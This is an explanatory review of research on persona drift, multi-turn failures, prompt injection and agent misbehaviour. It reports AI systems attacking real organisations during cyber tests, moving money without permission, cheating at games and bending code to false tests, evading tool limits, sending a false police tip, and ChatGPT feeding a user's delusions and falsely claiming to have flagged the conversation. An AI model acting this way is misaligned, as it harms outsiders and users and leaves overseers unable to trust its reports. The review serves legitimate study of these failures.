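Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure *persona drift*, a model's movement away from its default or assigned persona during a conversation. They studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 27, 32 and 70 billion weights. For each model, they took four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, debugger, ghost and oracle, and prepared five system prompts for each.
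2. They asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They then discarded responses in which the model hadn't taken on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses. The resulting list of numbers is a *role vector*.
4. They calculated the same kind of average for the model's ordinary responses, without a role.

The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the ordinary average and the average of the role vectors:

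$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The researchers used $v$ to calculate a total for each response, as in Chen and colleagues' probe. The higher the total, the more the activations resemble those of the default persona rather than those of an average role.

Lu and colleagues checked whether this line reflects a real pattern, since a line can be drawn between any two averages. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the role vectors differed most, and left the default persona out of the calculation. In all three models, the direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, analysts and consultants. When they added the default persona, it lay almost at the consultants' end.

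Moving the activations along the axis also changed what the models wrote. Qwen still gave its name as Qwen when a system prompt called it a debugger. When the researchers moved its activations away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed harder, it wrote about praying to "the god of the code".

Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. A version of Gemma trained only to continue text organised the roles in nearly the same way. When the researchers pushed such models towards the assistant end, the models' output about their own purpose referred more often to supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and used religious terms less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of a space of characters but holds it there only loosely.

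### Which conversations cause drift

To see how models change during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had another AI model play the user. They wrote short biographies for five invented users in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each user had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per area, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user in turn, in case the results depended on one model's quirks.

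In conversations about coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the normal range for the default persona. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI, they drifted much further from that persona. This happened with all three models, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then sorted the user's messages by their effect. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the default persona. The messages that moved them away from it included emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular literary voice, and demands that the model describe its inner experience, such as what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out".

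A model that leaves its default persona isn't necessarily harmful. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first response was from the default persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, and responses close to the default were very rarely harmful. But models playing a "demon" gave more harmful responses than models playing an "angel", even though both roles were about equally far from the default. Distance from the default persona is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show which persona the model has adopted.

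### Gradual drift or a quick reaction?

A graph of these therapy-like conversations seems to show a model gradually losing its character. To test this, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then used those numbers to predict the position of the model's next response on the axis and how far that position had moved since the previous response.

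The accuracy of these predictions, measured as $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for), was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change. To see why this difference matters, suppose each user message has an emotional intensity that can affect the model in one of two ways.

| Intensity of message | Distance from default if the latest message decides | Change | Distance from default if messages add up | Change |
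|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +2 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 5 | +3 | 7 | +5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | 14 | +2 |

If the effects of messages add up, a message of intensity 5 always moves the model by 5, so the message's intensity perfectly predicts the change. If the latest message alone sets the model's position, a message of intensity 5 moves a model at 2 by 3 and doesn't move a model already at 5. Intensity then predicts the model's position but not how far it moves, which is close to what Lu and colleagues found.

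A conversation can still drift gradually under that rule. If the user's messages become a little more emotional each time, the model's persona will shift with them. The drift may come from the conversation growing more intense, rather than from the model wearing down.

However, the result is weaker evidence against accumulation than it seems. People write each message in response to what came before, so the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation. A message such as "you're the only one who understands me" predicts a distant persona partly because people usually send it only after the chatbot has acted as a confidant for a while. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation, researchers need to put the same message at the end of different conversations.

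*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes a test that used conversations of up to 36 turns in which the chatbot had settled into one of two ways of relating to the user. The researchers copied each conversation, added the same neutral message to the copy, scored the response and threw the copy away, so that the test couldn't influence the rest of the conversation. Scores for the two kinds of conversation stayed about 60 points apart on the paper's scale, even after the researchers removed the prompt that had established the relationship. In a separate test, they pushed two models towards a more personal relationship and then back, and neither showed a lasting effect.

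These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, but the Bayesian account of context allows for both. A strongly emotional or technical message is good evidence about the kind of conversation, so it can outweigh much of what came before. A neutral message is about equally likely in either kind, so it barely changes the odds set by earlier messages. On this view, asking a chatbot for practical help would do more to restore its usual persona than changing the subject to something bland.

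One of Lu and colleagues' examples supports this. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it began giving unethical advice. When the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen's position moved back towards the default. After enough of these questions, it refused a request about fake passports in half of the repeated trials, although it had consistently answered such requests earlier. The recovery took several messages, so Qwen's behaviour depended on earlier messages as well as the latest one.

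Early mistakes also tend to continue. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, sets a requirement for the responses in each conversation. In 270 conversations with a simulated user, a model that broke the requirement in its opening response was more likely to break it again later. This may be self-continuation, but some conversations are probably harder than others throughout. In 45.9% of the cases where the opening response met the requirement, the model broke it within the next three exchanges.

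### Drift towards the default

The weakening influence of earlier instructions can't explain the changes in behaviour in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, because those models had no system prompt. It is a better explanation when a developer or user has assigned a persona and the model gradually stops following it.

Li and colleagues (2024), as described by Lu and colleagues, found that models departed from the persona in their system prompt within a few turns. They linked this to the models' attention heads giving less weight to the prompt over time. Luz de Araujo et al. (2026) found a similar loss of persona in seven newer models. As the dialogues went on, responses from models with an assigned persona became increasingly like those from models without one. The loss was greatest in conversations where the model also had a task to complete.

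Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, followed the process for longer. They prepared 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They ran every script with three models, once with no persona, once with a system prompt asking for sarcasm, and once with a system prompt asking for a cold, impersonal style. Another model, which the researchers had calibrated against five human raters, scored the resulting 90,000 responses on seven-point scales.

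All three models adopted both styles at the start. The table shows how far each model was from its own default early and late in the conversation. The sarcasm figures combine harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, and the coldness figures combine empathy and human-like presentation.

| Model | Sarcastic: early | Sarcastic: late | Cold: early | Cold: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
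| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, and all three models became warmer when they were supposed to be cold. Drift can therefore mean that a model becomes polite again after someone has asked it to stop, as well as that a polite assistant turns strange.

This is hard to reconcile with self-continuation as the main force, because dozens of sarcastic responses in the context should have encouraged more sarcasm. But the experiment can't separate the effect of fading instructions from the effect of the latest message. The scripts contained ordinary messages from someone who wanted help, so a model that follows the user's tone would also have softened. Because the scripts were fixed, the simulated user never answered sarcasm with sarcasm, as a real one might. The software also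 dropped the oldest text as the conversation grew, so some of the responses that might have sustained the persona were no longer in the context.

Gemini's sarcasm hardly changed over 100 turns, which shows that an assigned persona doesn't have to fade. But keeping to a persona isn't always a strength, because the persona may be harmful. In a separate test, Gemini adopted a deliberately harmful persona in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it every time.

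Reani and colleagues see little wrong with a company softening sarcasm, but they object to the loss of the cold style. Someone who asks about a diagnosis may prefer plain information to sympathy, and may trust a warm response more than it deserves. The return to warmth was about twice as large in finance, medicine and mental health as in entertainment, even though users had the best reasons to want a cold style in those first three fields.

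### Requests that arrive in pieces

A long conversation can also make a chatbot worse at its task without any change of character. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn, as people often do when they work out what they want along the way. Performance across six kinds of task fell by 39% on average. When the user supplied the same pieces in a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the instructions over several turns.

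Suppose a user asks for a program that lists a shop's best customers. The model assumes that "best" means the highest spending and writes the whole program. Two messages later, the user explains that "best" means the most frequent visits, and the model patches the old program when it should have started again. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models making early assumptions like this one and continuing to rely on them. This is another form of self-continuation, in which the model continues from its earlier guess instead of its earlier tone.

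Simulated users could produce such a result by garbling pieces of the task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), which uses a similar design, reports a manual check of 2,345 simulated messages. Of the messages that carried a piece of the task, 98.6% conveyed it properly. Poor simulation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, at least in experiments that check for it.

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) spread the answers to multiple-choice medical questions over several turns, instead of spreading out the question. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. In each later turn, the user suggested another wrong answer and asked whether the model would keep its answer or switch. The researchers counted a success only if the model chose correctly at first and never switched.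 The table gives results for four of the 17 models on MedQA, a set of questions based on American medical licensing exams.

| Model | Correct with all options at once | Correct throughout with options one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Average of all 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% |

Guo and colleagues call the difference a "conversation tax". Some of it is arithmetic, since a model with a 90% chance of making the right choice at each of three turns has only a 73% chance of being right at all three. The scoring is also strict, because a model that switches cannot change back, although it might in a real conversation.

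GPT-5.2 held on to correct answers with almost no loss of accuracy, but it was less steady when the right response was "none of the above". On difficult cases from medical journals, it rejected every wrong suggestion only 49% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculate large drops in the ability to reject wrong suggestions for most models. But their figures for the starting level are identical to those for ordinary accuracy, so the size of the drops is doubtful, though the final rates are low enough to be worrying by themselves.

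A model that gives up "none of the above" may be switching to a better answer or just complying with the user. To distinguish the two, Guo and colleagues compared how often models accepted right and wrong suggestions. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones, so its choices depended mostly on whether the suggestion was right. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47.2% of each. This looks like the tendency to comply with objections that Yao and colleagues found in post-trained models, and it would make a medical conversation with the model close to useless.

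None of these conversations was very long. In Guo and colleagues' study, models often failed within a few short turns, which suggests that what happens in a conversation matters more than the number of turns. *AttuneBench* (2026) tested 11 models on emotional conversations and found no significant difference in scores between those of up to 6 turns and longer ones of up to 11, although one measure fell as conversations went on. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and performance. Its conversations were short compared with the amount of text current models can read, so the result doesn't rule out problems in longer ones.

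Models also differ in which kinds of conversation make their answers worse. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions in conversations of varying length and structure. Each model had its own weaknesses, which didn't show up when the researchers asked each question on its own. A developer therefore can't assume that a conversation length that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

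### When two chatbots talk to each other

A human user keeps bringing new material into a conversation. Researchers can remove that influence by connecting two chatbots and letting them talk.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports on 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics. When both sides were copies of the same model, all the debates began in a similar way, but each model then moved towards its own style. The researchers converted the final responses into lists of numbers and compared the distances between them. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's final responses was greater than the typical spread among its own.

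The researchers call these end points *attractors*, a mathematical term for a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The same pattern appeared when the two copies had no sides to defend, and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random choices, so the attractors are not just a product of the debate format or of chance.

In 2025, Anthropic described a more extreme example, a "spiritual bliss" attractor. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then dissolved into exchanges of symbols. Nobody fully understands why this happens, but according to one explanation that Ko and Geiping cite, each copy reflects the other's positive tone slightly more strongly, and small biases compound. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last (an invented figure),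 the twentieth reply would be almost seven times as effusive as the opening message.

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku tended to draw its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano easily picked up its partners' habits. Conversations between chatbots are the clearest evidence that text written by models can change a conversation's direction without human help, but they don't show how strong this effect is when a chatbot talks to a person. A conversation with a user who mostly agrees and asks for more is probably closer to these conditions than one with a user who keeps bringing new problems.

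### Long conversations outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments stop at 15 or 20 turns, but many real conversations run much longer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses transcripts that users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, donated to researchers. With role-play and very short chats excluded, the 98 Character.AI transcripts averaged 64 turns and the 47 Replika transcripts averaged 564, largely because a few were very long. These users chose what to share, so the averages may not be typical.

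In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages eventually give a response that broke OpenAI's own rules. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so the statement is good evidence that the problem exists. OpenAI didn't publish how often the problem occurred or which mechanism caused it.

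In one conversation simulated by Lu and colleagues, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen's activations drifted away from its default persona, and it eventually promised to be with the user "forever" without suggesting that they talk to anyone else. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers replayed the user's messages but kept the activations near their normal range, Qwen encouraged contact with other people, so the drift seems to have contributed to the harm. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of one-sided attachment to chatbots, describes such a process as ending in an understanding of the relationship that the model "never would have accepted at the beginning of the conversation".

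Less intimate products drift as well. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with voice assistants for the care of older adults. The assistants departed from their assigned function, limits or procedure in 160 of the sessions, and in about 10% of all their turns. In five of the six kinds of session, these departures were rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In check-ins about memory and thinking, they occurred in 30% of turns 70% to 80% of the way through the session.

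Drift also varied by the kind of session. It stayed at or below 6% throughout sessions where people talked about their past, and was highest in sessions about physical health. Personal talk alone therefore doesn't make an assistant drift. Lu and colleagues' models lost a persona rather than an assigned procedure, and the two kinds of drift may need different tests.

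## What changes when the input comes from web pages, tools and other software?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel writes much of the text the chatbot responds to, but someone who asks an agent to fix a website may write only two sentences. The rest of the agent's context comes from files, search results, error messages and its own notes, and the user may never see it. The agent has to adapt to this text to do its job, but the text can also lead it to do things that nobody asked for.

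### Acting, observing and acting again

An agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads its context and writes an action, such as a request to open a file.
2. Other software carries out the action.
3. That software adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next action.

In symbols:

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, a_t,\, o_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the model draws from its probabilities, and $o_t$ is the result. All three go into the next context. The weights, $\theta$, stay the same during a task, so an agent that changes its approach halfway through is responding to what the loop has added to the context.

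Suppose an online shop charges too much for postage. In a single response, a chatbot could only list likely causes. An agent can open the shop's code, correct the postage rule and place a test order. If the total is still wrong, it can search again and find a second file that overrides the corrected rule. A single response could not have dealt with that file, because the user didn't know about it and it wasn't in the model's input at the start.

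The loop also gives the agent a chance to repair its mistakes. In an invented example, a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, so it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, that rises to 82%.

AI models can alternate between written reasoning and actions for hours without a message from a person. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models did this for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one run contained more than 1,800 actions.

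### Why text on a page can act like an instruction

Conventional programs usually keep instructions separate from data. A program that displays customer reviews won't delete one review because another contains an instruction to do so. A language model instead processes everything as one sequence of tokens. Markers in the sequence show which parts come from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the first two more authority. But this training only makes some responses more probable than others, so a tool's text can still influence the output.

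Developers can't solve the problem by training models to ignore every instruction on a page. If a user asks an agent to install a program using the maker's guide, the agent has to follow the guide's instructions, but these may include signing up for a newsletter that the user doesn't want. The agent has to work out which steps the user would approve of, often from a very short request. Someone can exploit this by planting instructions where an agent will read them, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. A page can also mislead an agent without anyone intending it.

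When an agent does something its user didn't want, it may have misread its situation, obeyed an instruction too literally, or recklessly continued the task despite signs that it could cause harm. Accurate information should stop an agent that has misread its situation, and better wording should stop one that is too literal, but a reckless agent may carry on even with both. More than one explanation can apply to the same incident.

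### Grok and the tone of other people's posts

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to public posts on X when users tag it. Its input then includes other posts in the thread, so people who never wrote to Grok can influence its replies. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish surname to hatred of white people, as NPR and other news outlets reported.

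xAI apologised on 12 July in a statement on X. It blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and had brought old instructions back into use, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. After testing different versions of the instructions, it identified three as responsible:

- Grok should tell it like it is, without being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
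- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post, and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused. During the incident, xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. It also removed a separate line from Grok's published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new system prompt.

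According to xAI, Grok followed its instructions too literally. xAI had told it to match the tone of posts, and some of those posts were hateful. xAI says it tested the instructions, but it didn't publish the results. OpenAI didn't report testing the separate changes that led to GPT-4o's flattery.

The account also leaves some of Grok's behaviour unexplained. TechCrunch quoted the historian Angus Johnston, who pointed out that in one widely shared thread Grok introduced the antisemitism itself and persisted when several users objected. Matching the tone of the thread can't explain that. The line about causing offence might explain it, and so might tendencies in the model's weights. An instruction to be blunt doesn't mention Hitler, so the model's training must have made that response reasonably likely once the instruction was in place.

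### Improving one number at the expense of others

An agent can also adapt to the results of its own actions. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when those results include a measure of success. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The term usually describes behavior that arises during training, but in this study the model's weights stayed fixed and the feedback affected it only through its context.

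In one experiment, a language model wrote Twitter posts and tried to make them more engaging. A second model stood in for the audience and compared the posts. The first model then saw its earlier posts and tried to improve on them. Over repeated rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, as scored by an automatic measure, though nobody had asked the model to be hostile.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent writes two revisions of its best post in every round. The polite revision gets 2% more engagement than the current post. The hostile one gets 10% more but adds 3 points on a 100-point scale of hostility. If the agent always keeps the more engaging revision, then after ten rounds engagement is 2.6 times its starting level and hostility has risen by 30 points. Keeping only the polite revisions would have raised engagement to 1.22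 times its starting level. A developer who tested only the first post would have found nothing wrong.

Pan and colleagues also studied agents whose actions failed. When an agent tried to pay an invoice from an account with too little money, it might respond to the error by transferring money from another account without permission. This is closer to recklessness than the engagement agent's overly literal reading of its instructions, because the payment agent treated a limit on what it could do as an obstacle to get around.

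Because these experiments used a simulated audience and simulated tools, they are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it occurs in real use. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes rising toxicity among the risks of such loops. It suggests that part of the cause is checking only the final result, which leaves an agent free to take harmful steps along the way.

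*COBALT* (2026) found related behaviour when it gave models incorrect tests for the programs they were writing. The models could change their programs but not the tests, and even recent models often adapted their code to the false feedback. If a program added prices correctly, for instance, a model might insert a special rule to produce the wrong total needed to pass a test. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced some of this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Adapting code to a wrong test is less clearly misconduct than the unauthorised transfer, since a programmer might also assume that an official test was right.

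*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, in a row. The models kept a memory of earlier games, and the answer was hidden where they could find it. Of the five models in the study, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in this setup. Each of these three played 20 such series. They often needed several games to discover how to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

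A model that has found the answer once knows where to look next time, which is a simpler explanation than the paper's claim that cheating is "addictive". Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling a model where the answer is without giving it any record of having cheated. Neither the experiment on repeated cheating nor the one with faulty tests measured engagement, so they support Pan and colleagues' general point about feedback more than their result about toxic posts.

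### Do requests to reconsider make agents more sycophantic?

The software that runs an agent's loop, often called *scaffolding*, may prompt the model to check or revise its work. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether such prompts increase sycophancy. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, was genuine. Each model did this under four conditions, for a total of 4,800 judgements. The table shows averages across the models.

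| What followed the first answer | Reviews judged genuine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| The user asked "Are you sure?" | 62.8% | 58.6% |
| The user said the answer was wrong | 70.9% | 54.2% |
| The model listed reasons for and against, then answered again | 65.8% | 56.9% |

Jittham concludes that scaffolding amplifies sycophancy. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model, although the question added no new information. But accuracy also fell when a model reviewed its own reasons without the user expressing an opinion. Some of the loss may therefore come from reconsidering a hard task rather than from sycophancy.

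Judging more reviews genuine is also a poor measure of agreement with the user, because the user argued for "fake" whenever the model had answered "genuine". And whenever the model's first answer was wrong, the user was right to object.

Some of the figures contradict each other. After an objection, models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. That should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop is 6.3. GPT-4.1 judged 185 of the 200 reviews genuine, then changed 31 answers after the objections. Only 15 reviews had been judged fake, so at least 16 of the changes were from genuine to fake. The number judged genuine should therefore have fallen, but the paper reports that it rose to 193.

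The models were also old when the paper appeared in August 2026, and they used no tools. Jittham argues that the results are a lower bound for real agents, but tools could equally reduce the problem by letting a model check facts. Yao and colleagues' experiments on objections are better evidence that post-trained models give in too easily. It is still unclear whether scaffolding makes this worse.

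### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, among test runs the first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others of similar severity.

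The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that it uses in its released products, which is normal for such tests.

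In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to a failure of the test setup than of the models' alignment. It said false information in the prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

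Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a model misreading what the task allowed. The fictional target shared its name with a real company. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued the attack. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model was still reckless to attack a company it had recognised as real without checking whether it was allowed.

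Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described these events as part of a simulation. To check whether the evidence had been unclear, researchers showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs at only about 1% of its actions. The model's context, including the statement that it was in a simulation and the record of its earlier actions, seems to have changed how it interpreted the same evidence.

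If the false belief had caused the behaviour, evidence against it should have stopped the model. The researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the unwanted actions about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

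So misreading explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. A model that writes that its target may be real and carries on anyway is acting recklessly. The same behaviour could also reflect a tendency to continue whatever the context already contains. To test this, the researchers inserted a message from the user that limited the model to the systems named in its task:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
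|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These results show both the pull of the latest message and self-continuation. The reminder was very effective when it was the last thing the model read, but three turns of the model's own activity removed more than half of its effect. An instruction given at the start of a thousand-action task may therefore need repeating. The replays began from transcripts that already contained the model's plan or its harmful actions, so they may overstate how readily the model would ignore a reminder in a new task.

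The third model, an internal research model, lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere and, after a long examination of whether the internet was real, concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It then broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

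That conclusion looked premature after researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance that the model had stopped. If its decisions depended on one another, it might never stop. When researchers gave the model a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, it always used it within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The original test may have encouraged recklessness by offering no acceptable way to fail.

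The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented the harm in all these incidents, but the institute's results make it harder to blame the models' behaviour on misconfiguration alone.

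All of these models had been told to break into something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would harm outsiders while doing ordinary office work. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

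### A false tip to the police

Agents have also done unwanted things on ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own page-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal real-world effect.

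In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the submission until Anthropic told them in October. They found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

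Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. This fits the cases of the paid data and the page-reading tool, and such persistence is a milder form of the recklessness in the cybersecurity tests. It fits the police tip less well, because Anthropic's description of the task does not suggest that the model was working around an obstacle. The instruction was to think of something a person might do on the page and do it, and the model seems to have followed it too literally. Excluding forms from the task, or ending it before the final click, would probably have prevented the tip.

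The wording of a task can't exclude everything, though. Fortune describes a separate case in which Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Chan reports a related point about the July incidents from Gan, an outside expert. Gan argued that people who give an AI system a goal and let it decide how to reach it shouldn't be surprised when it technically achieves the goal in a way they never intended.

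## How can a chatbot that follows its user strengthen a false belief?

A chatbot can do harm without using any tools if it helps convince its user of something false. Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues want to get her sacked. She tells a chatbot, which sympathises and picks out details that fit her suspicion, such as a meeting nobody told her about. The next day she comes back more confident and with more details, because she has started looking for them. Her account is now longer and more convincing, and the chatbot supports that too.

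In a *delusional spiral*, exchanges like these make a user increasingly confident in a false belief. The chatbot adapts its responses to the user's messages, partly because training has rewarded agreement, and the user adapts their beliefs to the responses. Dohnány and colleagues, in *Nature Mental Health*, describe a feedback loop between chatbots' tendencies and people's cognitive biases. They argue that the loop can also deepen the user's attachment to the chatbot and increase their isolation. An isolated user has fewer friends who might question the belief.

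News reports often call this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking, but many people in a delusional spiral have only delusions. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that the term is descriptive, not an established diagnosis.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

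The best-documented spiral is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father and small-business owner in Toronto. He had no psychiatric history and at first used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments, according to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Over 21 days in May 2025, he came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) puts the exchange at more than a million words and 300 hours. If all of that fell within the three weeks, Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day.

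Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the NSA and other government agencies about security flaws.

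Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and by Jutla and colleagues' count ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. Reassurance from fifty separate mathematicians would have been strong evidence, but ChatGPT's later reassurances added very little because they came from the same model, reading a conversation that already contained its earlier ones.

He finally gave up the false belief with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Gemini is a different model and hadn't written the earlier replies, and either difference could explain why it helped him more.

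Brooks then told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and when he asked if that was true, it said it had flagged the conversation itself. A few hours later, it told him the case was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". These claims were false, because ChatGPT had no way to request a review. OpenAI confirmed this to Adler, who had worked there for four years and still found the claims convincing enough to check.

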